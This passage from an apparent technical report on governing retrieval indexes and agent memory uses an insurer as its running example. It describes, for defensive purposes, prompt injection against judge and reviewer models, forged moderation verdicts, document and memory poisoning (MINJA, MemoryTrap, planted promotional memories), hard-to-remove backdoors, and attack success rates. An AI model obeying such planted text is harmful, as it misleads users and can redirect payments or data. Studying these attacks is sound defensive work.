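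The researchers link the collapse to larger batches, but those batches held eight papers each, and an earlier batch of seven had gone well. The model had to fetch each paper from a web address, and they acknowledge that it may have failed to do so. Whatever the cause, it returned a neat table of findings with no warning. A simple program can catch such fabrications by checking that each quoted phrase appears in the document.

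Models are more clearly useful as assistants to people. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages elsewhere in Wikipedia that may contradict the page an editor is reading. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the tool than with the search engines and chatbots of their choice. The tool also flagged 44 of 700 random facts, and people confirmed 23 of those.

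The researchers estimate from those 23 that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact in it. If the insurer's index is similar, a check for contradictions will mostly find honest mistakes and old versions. These should go to the stewards for correction, not to the people who investigate attacks.

A judge also needs something reliable to compare a document with. One filter in *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) relies on what the model has already learned. It sometimes discards sound passages, and it keeps any document it cannot judge, so it would be nearly useless for checking a repairer's prices, which no model has learned.

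A reference can make an automated judge more accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which are fast judges that return probabilities without writing text. On one set of difficult questions, they picked the better of two answers 67% to 85% of the time without a reference answer and 82% to 93% of the time with one. The insurer's judge should likewise see the last approved price list beside the new one.

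Fast judges can pass doubtful cases to a slower, stronger model. On one benchmark, sending 17% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same accuracy as using Opus for every case. On the harder set, sending 60% still left accuracy about two points lower than using Opus for every case.

### Text aimed at the judge

A document that can inject instructions into the assistant may also be able to inject them into the model that reviews it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an early attack that succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against four open models. Authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in academic papers, a practice that the machine-learning conference ICLR now treats as misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), one such instruction led GPT-4o-mini to give top marks to nearly 57% of papers. GPT-5-mini was less susceptible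 but still affected.

The best current judges are much harder to steer in this way. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator, it reversed only 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts from Claude and GPT models. It reversed 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and between 0% and 49% for the 14 decision models. An organisation should therefore test the particular judge it plans to use, especially if that judge is a small model.

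A false statement can work where a direct command fails. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a decision model, on harmful requests and phishing emails. Jev let through 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged when they added a forged verdict saying the content had already passed moderation. The same forgeries never worked on harmful requests, where Jev had a list of specific harms to look for. They conclude that Jev is more robust when it has a clear rule to check than when it must form an overall judgment.

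This is a reason for the insurer to ask narrow questions. "Does any price exceed the last approved one by more than 10%?" is safer than "Is this document trustworthy?" The answer should include both prices so that a program can compare them. The insurer should ignore any claim in the document that someone has already checked it, because the insurer keeps its approvals in its own records.

### When a change needs a new review

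Approval applies only to the version of a document that was reviewed. The NSA and its partners call for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and advise dataset curators to remove altered items or flag them for review. A hash shows that a document has changed but not whether the change matters, so software should compare the new text with the approved version and sort the differences by importance.

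At the insurer, a spelling correction could pass after the automated checks alone. An edit should go back to a person if it changes a figure, a date, an exclusion, payment details or who qualifies for something. That decision should depend on the text, not on the author's description of the edit, because an author could describe deleting the word "not" as a minor correction. The checks should also compare each new version with the last one a person fully reviewed, to catch gradual rises like the repairer's 1.5% a month.

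Even if a document stays the same, it needs a review when its source changes owner or when a team asks to use it for something new, such as training. The index team should also repeat the answer tests before adopting a new chunk length.

The person who makes a change should not approve it. Authors tend to read what they meant to write, and if they could approve their own changes, an attacker would need to steal only one employee's account. The insurer should therefore require a second person to sign each revision. In a small team, two people can approve each other's edits. An approver who knows less about the subject can still confirm where the new figure came from.

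### Urgent exceptions

Suppose a storm hits on a Saturday and the repair network sends a list of emergency contractors with temporary rates. Waiting for Monday's review would leave customers without help. A duty manager whom the owner has authorised in advance could release the list after a shorter check, giving a written reason.

Attackers often invent emergencies, so the exception should never waive the origin check. The manager should call the repair network on a number already on file, not one in the email. The exception should apply only to that document and list the steps the manager skipped. It should also expire at a set time, such as noon on Tuesday, by which the full review must finish.

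The design in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* shows how to enforce that time. A timer hides the item at the deadline unless the checks have approved it, and a late approval brings it back. The time for which staff can see an unchecked item then has a limit:

exposure ≤ deadline + time the system takes to hide the item

The timer has to run separately from the review queue. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues ran the timer through the review queue, a backlog kept unchecked items visible for about five times as long as intended.

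Automatic expiry can remove clean items before they are checked. This happened to all six clean items in the backlog test, although five came back during the test. The insurer should therefore set the expiry time longer than a review normally takes, and warn the reviewer before the emergency list expires. If the same sender needs an exception every month, the ordinary review is probably too slow for that sender.

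### Text that a model wrote

Suppose the assistant misreads a policy and drafts a letter saying the policy covers flood damage to a garden wall. An employee sends the letter and files it in the correspondence folder, which the system copies into the index every night. The next time someone asks about garden walls, the assistant retrieves its own mistake from a genuine company letter, which passes every origin check because an employee sent it.

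Such text can also look like independent confirmation. If the assistant has drafted ten letters from one poisoned price list, a defence that counts agreeing documents counts the list and the letters as eleven sources instead of one.

Model-written text therefore needs its own rule. The software that creates the text should label it and record the passages that went into it. The text should stay out of the index by default. If the owner admits it for a particular purpose, it should have no higher trust level than its least trusted source and should never count as additional support for that source. A staff member who corrects a draft and takes responsibility for its content, rather than just clicking "send", becomes its author, and the ordinary review then applies.

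The review can compare the text with its sources. *RAG Deserves an Index* (2026) proposes that a model prepare text for the index in advance and that the system validate each entry against the passage it came from. In the garden-wall case, such a check could catch the misreading, since the policy does not support the letter. It would not help if the policy were false, because an accurate summary of a poisoned document repeats its false content.

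Some model-written text enters an index without anyone filing it, as the descriptions in He's building-rules system did. Those descriptions carried no record of their source documents. The insurer should ask its index team which parts of the index a model wrote. Notes that an agent saves for itself raise the same problem and need their own approval rules.

The rule also applies to the insurer's next fine-tuning set. Its existing transcripts may predate the assistant, but in later calls staff will sometimes read the assistant's answers aloud. Training on those calls would teach the new model the old one's mistakes. The insurer should mark calls that involved the assistant and leave them out unless someone has checked the answers.

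## How should content be kept current, withdrawn and removed from every copy?

Prices and laws change after content passes its admission review, and owners sometimes discover that something they approved was wrong. By then the content may exist in many forms besides the original file, and the organisation has to update or remove all of them.

### After admission

A basic search index treats a document as either present or absent. Owners need more states than these, because an old version of a policy and a forged price list should be handled differently.

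| Status | When it applies | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The owner has validated it and it has not expired | Use it |
| Overdue | The review date has passed and nobody has rechecked it | Use it with a warning or stop using it, as the owner decided in advance |
| Replaced | A newer version has taken over | Use it only for questions about the period it covered |
| Withdrawn | The owner has found it false, unauthorised or unsafe | Never use it, though investigators may read it |
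| Deleted | Nobody has a reason or a right to keep it | Nothing, since only a record of the deletion remains |

Replaced documents belong in an archive because an old version is sometimes the right one. If a customer reports an accident from March 2025, the insurer must apply the policy wording that was in force then. The test questions in *TimelyRAG* (2026) include such cases, in which older clauses still apply to a particular group of people. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Cymbler and colleagues in which searching a corpus of only current laws returned the wrong version of a provision.

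Each version therefore needs a start date and an end date, and the search should keep only versions for which

start ≤ date of the event < end

For a question about an accident, the relevant date is the day of the accident, not the day someone asks about it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested a date filter on questions about statutes. The system identified the date each question concerned and searched only the law in force on that date. Accuracy fell substantially without the filter.

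Dates on whole documents can be too coarse. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives the example of a 2018 document containing a fact that remains true until 2022, and argues for recording when each fact is valid. That would be a lot of work for 60,000 documents, but the insurer could do it for the few clauses that expire before the rest of their document.

Scheduled revalidation finds documents that have gone out of date but have not been replaced. Suppose that each month 1% of the insurer's 2,000 outside documents on prices, limits and payment details become wrong without anyone noticing. If stewards recheck each document once a year, an error lasts six months on average, and about 120 documents are wrong at any time (2,000 × 1% × 6). Quarterly checks would cut that to about 30 but, at ten minutes per document, would take about 1,330 hours a year instead of 330.

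The insurer can save some of those hours by tying reviews to events, such as a change in the law or a new supplier contract. It also needs a default for documents that nobody rechecks in time. A repairer's price list can safely drop out of the index after 45 days, because a new one should have arrived. The insurer should keep a policy wording in the index and send a reminder to the document owner's manager, because removing it would leave staff with no answer about cover.

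### Why old versions keep turning up

Loading a new version of a file into an index does not remove the old one unless someone has linked the two. The old file may have a different name, or a copy may be in another team's folder. As with the 30-day and 60-day deadlines described earlier, similarity alone cannot distinguish the old version from the new one.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a search engine returns outdated documents, using questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The search engine held both the current and earlier versions of each article. When it ranked documents by their text alone, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalising older documents reduced the outdated share to 50%, but it also reduced the current share to 70%.

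In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly when given the current passage and two irrelevant ones, and declined the rest. Adding the outdated passage lowered correct answers to 81% and raised wrong ones to 15%, even though the prompt included today's date and each document's last modification date, and told the model to prefer the newest information. Putting the newest passage first raised the model's accuracy to 88%, but lowered that of a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 54% to 41%.

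Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice had changed. They gave a model one genuine but outdated document with each question, and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without a document. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions. This test is harsher than most real searches because the model had no current document to contradict the old one.

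The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models followed outdated documents. In one experiment, an outdated document made a Llama model change 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model change 37%. These rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge. Companies often give their assistants a similar instruction to stop them from making things up, but it also makes them more likely to repeat outdated content.

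Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. They showed models the same old document with a current date from either before or after the advice changed, and the answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An index should therefore store an expiry date with each passage, such as "valid until 30 June 2026", and the system should pass both to the model, because a publication date alone doesn't show whether the advice still applies.

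The same problem occurs in agents' memories. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), adding an obsolete statement to the prompt did more harm than adding an unrelated one of the same length, even though the prompt also contained the correction. Whenever the obsolete statement made an answer wrong, the answer repeated the old value.

Linking versions to one another addresses the cause more directly. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025), the version-tracking system mentioned earlier, also records what changed from one version to the next. It answered every question about a specific version correctly, while an ordinary system answered 55% correctly. It found 60% of changes that no changelog mentioned, while ordinary systems found 10% at most. The test had only 100 questions, all about software documentation, and with the small model Llama 3 8B the overall advantage shrank to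 8 percentage points (55% against 47%).

*ContextNest* reports a smaller gain from letting the assistant use only approved, current versions. The assistant passed 29 of 30 test questions this way, compared with 27 or 28 using keyword search. It also used about a third as much text per question, which may matter more to a company that pays by the token.

### A graph of copies

Lineage is easiest to manage as a graph in which each item is a point and an arrow runs from it to anything made from it. Arrows run from a document to its passages, from each passage to its embedding, and from each embedding to the index that contains it. Arrows also run from passages to cached answers, summaries and memories, and from any training text to the model's weights.

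The organisation can follow the arrows forward from a bad document to find everything it may have affected, or backward from a bad answer to find its possible sources. Many items have several sources, so deleting everything downstream of a bad document would destroy good content. The organisation can delete an item if all its sources are gone, but if some remain, it should rebuild the item from those.

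*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets out the same procedure for an agent's memory: find the affected items, mark them invalid, remove cached copies that the agent is no longer allowed to use, and rebuild the rest from authorised material. The software has to record the links between each item and its sources when it creates the item. Without those links, people can only look for affected items by searching for similar wording, which will miss a summary that puts the same claim in different terms.

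### Withdrawing one false rule

Suppose a repairer writes in a covering letter in September that bumper replacements under £600 no longer need an inspection. An employee copies the sentence into a claims guidance page, and a colleague approves it without calling the assessors. In December, an assessor finds a car with damage behind a new bumper and asks why nobody inspected it. The owner of the guidance withdraws the rule.

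Meanwhile, staff have repeated the rule to customers on the phone, and in November the insurer fine-tuned a new version of its model on calls that included some of these. The insurer now has to deal with nine kinds of copy.

| Copy | How the insurer finds it | What it does | Can it remove the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter and the guidance page | The assessor's report and the page's change history | Takes both out of use and keeps them as evidence | Yes, once nobody needs the evidence |
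| Copies in team folders | Hashes for exact copies, a similarity search for edited ones | Withdraws them | Yes, if it finds them |
| Passages and embeddings | The document's identifier, stored with each passage | Hides them at once, then cleans the index | Yes, after the cleaning |
| Cached answers | The log of passages behind each answer | Clears them | Yes |
| Summaries that a model wrote for the index | Lineage records | Rebuilds them from the remaining sources | Yes, if the records exist |
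| Notes in the assistant's memory | Records of the sessions that used the passage, and a search for the claim | Deletes or corrects them | Mostly, though reworded notes may survive |
| Letters to customers | Correspondence records | Sends corrections and withdraws the indexed copies | No, customers have them |
| Backups | The backup schedule | Waits for them to expire | Not immediately |
| The model fine-tuned in November | The list of transcripts used in training | Restores the earlier model or retrains | Not by deleting the transcripts |

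Restoring a backup can undo a withdrawal. If an engineer restores the index in February from a backup made the previous November, the false rule comes back. The insurer needs to keep a separate list of withdrawals and reapply it after every restoration. The nightly copying program should check the same list, or it will reload the page from a team folder.

Removing the rule also does not correct decisions people have already made. The insurer can use the log of answers to find which staff received the rule and on which claims. Someone then has to decide which cars to inspect.

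### Deleted records that survive in summaries

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent deletes only the original record. They planted random codes in users' conversations, let the system summarise the conversations, deleted the codes from the originals, and then asked the agent for them. It still revealed about 20% of the codes, roughly as many as when nothing had been deleted. Rewriting the summaries, removing them or blanking out the codes in them each reduced that share to zero.

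The deletion test covered only 50 conversations per setting. It also looked for exact codes, which are easier to find and remove than a reworded rule about bumpers. *MemCut* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which an agent may infer a deleted fact from other parts of a conversation. It treats deleting a disclosure and everything derived from it as only a starting point, and each of its test facts has up to ten supporting remarks.

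Telling an agent to forget something is less reliable than deleting it through the database. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a system that can remove only the notes its search returns leaves others behind. Another system, which could overwrite notes but not delete them, handled nearly all requests to replace a fact but kept most of the facts that users asked it to delete. Some systems only rank old memories lower. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the right question can still retrieve them.

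### How thoroughly to delete

Many vector indexes delete entries in two stages. *ANNLib* (2026) describes a common design in which the software first marks an entry with a "tombstone" so that searches skip it. A later clean-up removes the entry and reconnects its neighbours. The delay avoids rebuilding the index after every deletion.

Some products never reach the second stage. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, loaded 5,000 records into each of three systems and tried to delete 500. In ChromaDB, the records disappeared from search results, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the file on disk. The type of FAISS index they tested has no delete function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests it kept the data too, although the researchers couldn't check directly because of its storage format.

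An embedding can reveal part of the text it was made from. Researchers used a public tool that turns embeddings back into words to recover 26% of people's names and 46% of locations from 98 deleted Wikipedia biographies. The tool recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, whose shorthand was unlike its training text. An attacker needs access to the raw files or a backup.

They propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when deletion is due, which reduced recovery to zero. This also makes copies in backups unreadable, as long as no copy of the key survives. They warn that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key recoverable from the disk.

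How thoroughly the insurer must remove something depends on why it is removing it. A tombstone hides the false bumper rule from searches within seconds, which is enough to stop it from affecting new answers. To remove a customer's medical details, including when the customer has a legal right to erasure, the insurer must also clean the index files and deal with the backups.

### Removing content from trained weights

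The insurer cannot find the bumper rule by searching the weights of the November model. To remove the rule, it can restore an earlier model, retrain without the affected transcripts, or try to make the model unlearn them.

Restoring the October model is the quickest fix, if the insurer kept it and knows that the rule arrived later, but it loses whatever else the model learned in November. Retraining takes longer but keeps the good transcripts. A fine-tuned model must be retrained from the provider's original model, so the insurer must have kept the training set and settings, and the provider must still offer the same original. If the fault is in the original model, retraining is far more expensive for the provider, and the insurer cannot do it. The insurer can only report the fault, restrict the tasks it uses the model for, or change provider.

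While the insurer retrains its model, it can put the correct rule in the prompt. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. Putting the correction in the prompt is a reasonable stopgap for a wrong fact, but it would not disable a backdoor.

Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights, takes less computation than retraining, but the unwanted material often comes back. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a review, reports that adversarial prompts can recover it, as can a small amount of further training on harmless related data. The review concludes that current methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it. A company that unlearns a record in March and fine-tunes the model in June could therefore accidentally restore the record.

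Compression can have the same effect. Companies often store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. If the compressed format can hold only multiples of 0.1, a weight of 0.42 becomes 0.4. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.44, it still becomes 0.4, and the change is lost. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, note that compression damages forgetting more than general ability. In tests on Llama-2-7B, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the worst effects with 4-bit weights, while 8-bit models mostly behaved like the uncompressed one. One method appeared to make the model forget almost completely even at 4 bits, but methods of that type can do so by damaging the rest of the model.

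Newer unlearning methods work better under compression. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning survived both 8-bit and 4-bit compression on several models and datasets. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits. Compression did not increase the knowledge the model retained from a set of books, but it raised the score for knowledge retained from a set of news articles by about 9 points, to 29.

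An organisation that relies on unlearning should test the compressed model it will deploy, and test it again after any further training. It should also ask each question many times, because a model that usually gives a safe answer may still occasionally produce the forgotten one. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes repeated sampling among its recovery methods for this reason.

Backdoors are harder to unlearn because someone first has to know what the model should forget. The insurer can use the poisoned transcripts as examples if it has found them, but if it only suspects a backdoor, it has neither the trigger nor the examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier paper cited in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), gives its conclusion in its title. Researchers are still proposing remedies, such as *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive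 Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). Further training on clean text is not a dependable substitute, since the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted faded only slowly. The insurer's model is cheap to rebuild, so retraining it from a clean starting point is safer.

Unlearning requests can be attacks. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes requests designed to manipulate a model's reasoning and answers when its operator carries them out. A removal request therefore needs the same checks on the sender's identity and authority as a new document.

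### Responding to a poisoning incident

If the assessor's question about bumpers looks like the result of a deliberate attack, the steward first contains it by suspending the guidance page and everything else from the same repairer, and by stopping the nightly copying from that source. Before anyone deletes anything, the custodian saves a copy of the index and the logs, because cleaning up would destroy the evidence of how the rule got in.

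Investigators next trace the answer to the passages behind it. If the system logged those passages, the investigators have a short list to check. Otherwise they have to rerun the search on an index that may have changed since. Even a complete log does not show which passages caused the error, but two tools from the same research team address that problem.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, a tool for tracing wrong answers to poisoned passages. Given a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, it retrieves the five closest passages, and a language model judges whether each one pushes towards that answer. The tool sets aside those that do and searches again until it has five that do not. In tests of three attacks on three question sets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. Accuracy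 stayed above 96% when attackers added text designed to mislead the judging model.

RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested four of these attacks in *Who Taught the Lie?* and found that the tool missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned passages, depending on the attack and question set. Instructions in the poisoned text had misled the judging model.

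Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, works through the corpus in batches, starting with the passages closest to the question, and checks whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer. It stops when enough batches do not. It then gives each candidate passage a score:

responsibility = (*similarity* + *relevance* + *influence*) / 3

Similarity compares the embeddings of the passage and the question. Relevance uses a language model to measure how well their meanings match. Influence is how probable the wrong answer becomes when a model reads that passage alone. The tool puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then splits the candidates into two groups by average score and flags the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Across five question sets and nine attacks, it missed fewer than 1% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the sound ones. A trace took about two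 seconds.

Both tools depend on someone noticing a wrong answer and reporting it honestly, and neither establishes which answer is true. RAGForensics instructs its judge to ignore whether the answer is correct, so if a user reported a correct answer as wrong, the tool could flag the genuine guidance behind that answer. An attacker with a staff account might use this to get good documents removed. The tool should therefore only suspend passages, and the owner should decide whether to withdraw them.

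A traced passage does not prove an attack, since an honest but outdated page can push the model towards a wrong answer just as strongly. One useful check, from RAGForensics, is to remove the suspect passages and ask the question again. If the wrong answer persists, the fault probably lies in the model. RAGOrigin always divides its candidates into two groups, so investigators should run this check before accepting its result. The RAGForensics paper acknowledges that its method cannot trace attacks that cause random errors instead of an answer the attacker chose.

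Once investigators have the passages, they follow the lineage graph forward to everything derived from them and back to their source. They should also examine the source's other documents, because an attacker who placed one false rule may have placed several.

To restore the service, the insurer can remove the affected items one by one or return to a saved version of the whole index from before the attack. Removing items individually keeps recent good documents but may miss an affected one. Restoring an old version is more certain if the date of the attack is known, but staff lose every correction made since, and the stewards have to readmit those documents. ContextNest saves checkpoints of the whole collection, so an investigator can see which versions were in use on a given day. Before reopening the service, the steward should repeat the questions that exposed the problem, in several wordings.

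The insurer then has to tell the people affected. Claims staff need to know which answers to disregard, and customers need corrections if the rule changed a decision about their claim. The owners of other systems that use the same corpus, such as fraud screening, need the list of withdrawn items to check their own copies.

### Keeping evidence without keeping content in use

Investigators need the false page, the letter it came from and the log of who approved it. A lawyer may also impose a legal hold, an order to preserve anything relevant to a dispute. But the letter may contain a customer's details that the insurer should delete. Append-only records make this conflict worse because existing entries can't be deleted.

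The insurer can keep the false rule without using it by moving the page to a restricted store that only investigators and lawyers can open, and that neither the assistant nor the nightly copying program can read. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for agents' memories, called Kumiho, which keeps every old version for auditors but leaves outdated ones out of searches unless someone explicitly asks for them. A filter on a shared index gives weaker protection than a separate store, because one faulty setting can put the withdrawn page back into use.

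Personal details need more than restricted access. The insurer can black out the customer's name and injuries in the letter and keep the sentence about bumpers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this kind of redaction, shorter retention periods and, for some kinds of event, not collecting the data. It argues that some systems cannot lawfully or safely keep complete records, even if they would be useful after a failure.

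The append-only log can hold a hash of each document instead of its text. If the insurer later deletes the document, the log still proves that an item with that hash entered the index on a certain day and that a named person approved it. But short text is easy to recover from its hash by guessing. A century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, for example, and a computer can hash them all in a moment to find the match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, store that number separately, and destroy it along with the document.

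Encrypting each document under its own key has a similar effect on logs that already contain full text, because destroying the key makes that entry unreadable without altering the rest. The insurer must not destroy the key to an item under a legal hold. Each hold should list the items it covers, the reason and a review date, so that a dispute over one bumper does not stop the insurer from deleting anything else. When the hold ends, the owner should carry out any deletions the hold delayed.

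## How should the memory of AI agents be governed?

People load documents into a corpus at known times, so someone can check each one first. An agent writes to its own memory throughout the working day, often without telling anyone, and much of what it saves comes from emails, web pages and files written by outsiders. If each of the insurer's 2,000 claims staff caused the assistant to save five notes a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take about 167 hours every day.

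Users may not know that the notes exist. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy in commercial assistants, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and several others have memory switched on unless the user opts out. Notes can also have several authors. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists the agent, its user, other agents and the organisation that publishes its rules as possible authors. It argues that a memory system needs a policy on who may create, approve, edit, delete or share each note.

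### From an email to a trusted note

Suppose a fraudster poses as one of the insurer's approved repairers and emails a claims handler to say that the firm has changed its bank account. The email can end up directing a payment in four steps:

1. **Write.** The assistant reads the email while summarising the claim. Its developer has told it to save useful facts, so it saves the new account number. The email needs no hidden command.
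2. **Storage.** The note gives the repairer's name and account number but not the sender's address, or the fact that nobody confirmed the change. If the assistant later condenses its notes, any remaining trace of the email may disappear.
3. **Recall.** Three weeks later, the handler asks for a payment instruction to the same repairer. The memory search finds the note because it matches the request, and a search by similarity takes no account of reliability.
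4. **Action.** The model receives the note alongside the handler's own preferences and puts the fraudster's account number in the draft. A person still has to release the payment, but the draft comes from the company's own assistant.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the poisoned write can take effect weeks or months later. By then the handler may have forgotten the email, and the logs of that session may be gone.

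Attackers can make an agent more likely to write their content to memory. Dash and colleagues describe repeating a claim throughout a document so that an agent summarising a long session treats it as important. An attacker can also invent a record of a successful past task, which the agent then copies. Agents that save completed tasks as reusable procedures may count every run without an error as a success, so a malicious step becomes more firmly established each time the agent uses it.

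OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes a vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that researchers at Cisco found and named MemoryTrap. A developer copied a software project, the agent offered to install some missing packages, and the developer agreed. Malicious content then reached the agent's memory and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. It also reached the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model treats as especially authoritative, and could influence later sessions in unrelated projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, which closed the route that Cisco had reported.

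The article's author co-leads the entry on memory and context poisoning (ASI06) in OWASP's top ten risks for agentic applications. The author recommends giving memory the same scrutiny as credentials and code execution paths. For the insurer, that means treating a change to the assistant's memory more like a software change than a new line in a chat log.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack called MINJA drew attention to shared memory in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only type questions, but those questions lead the agent to store false records that it later uses for other people. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original tests, MINJA got false records stored in over 95% of attempts and produced the wrong result in over 70% on most datasets.

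Sunil and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack in January 2026 on an agent that looks up hospital records. They tried 50 wordings of a false notice that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, then asked about the first patient. The original tests had mostly used a nearly empty memory, so the team also ran the attack after storing six genuine records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient.

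| Memory before the attack | Records recalled per question | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records resembled the later question more closely than the poisoned ones did, so they made up most of the three records recalled. When the agent recalled more records, poisoned ones were included again. The last two rows also involved four poisoned queries instead of two, but that change alone had made little difference.

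The researchers infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to poison. Their test is weak evidence for this, because it involved one pair of patients and a search that compared spelling instead of meaning. The protection also depends on how much genuine memory exists about the particular target. Every new claim at the insurer starts with none, so its situation is closer to the table's first row.

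Two studies from mid-2026 tested attackers who cannot talk to the agent and can only send it something to read. In June, Dash and colleagues gave 3,240 poisoned items to two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the poisoned content 34% of the time and HERMES 67%, averaged across attack types. In a later session, the stored notes affected 17% of OpenClaw's responses and 65% of HERMES's. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

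The difference comes largely from design. HERMES saves notes more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model runs a search. False facts with no command attached got into HERMES's memory 65% of the time and into OpenClaw's 8%.

In July, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) reported higher rates in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five memory designs, each running on four models. In one example, which closely resembles the bank-account fraud, an email announces that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. The agents stored about 98% of the poison and acted on it in about 60% of tests. Most of these designs save nearly everything they receive, which probably explains why the storage rate is so much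 higher than in the June study. The attacker could also reword each email to match requests that the user was likely to make. The least vulnerable design, ExpeL, treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, and acted on the poison in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model.

Even crude falsehoods in an agent's memory can do a lot of damage. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) took 120 questions and, for each one, added three short false exchanges to an agent's memory. One exchange gave the wrong number of playlists on a user's music account. The false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the memory's contents, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

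All these figures come from laboratories. The best count of attempts in ordinary use comes from Microsoft, whose security researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. In February 2026 they reported that 31 companies in more than a dozen industries had used 50 different prompts to try to plant promotional memories. Many of the prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

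Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many left a memory behind. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in Microsoft's own Copilot. All 31 senders were legitimate businesses, and free tools let any website add such a button. The method is therefore easy and already in use, at least for marketing.

### Why no single check is enough

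Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compared defences on 1,227 cases and ten models, and sorted the attacks by how the harm arises. A direct attack puts the harmful content in one note, such as a false address for a company's software service. A split attack spreads it over several notes that look harmless. For example, one note records that there are two services, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. In a dormant attack, a note causes harm only when an ordinary event occurs. An example is a note to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address.

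The figures below are the percentage of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, except for the last column, which gives accuracy with no attack.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | All attacks | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 | 93.7 |
| Language model judges each note before saving | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 93.8 |
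| Recall favours reliable sources | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 94.0 |
| SmoothLLM, which compares responses to altered inputs | 9.2 | 31.4 | 37.6 | 28.1 | 93.2 |
| Combination of checks at saving and recall | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 93.8 |

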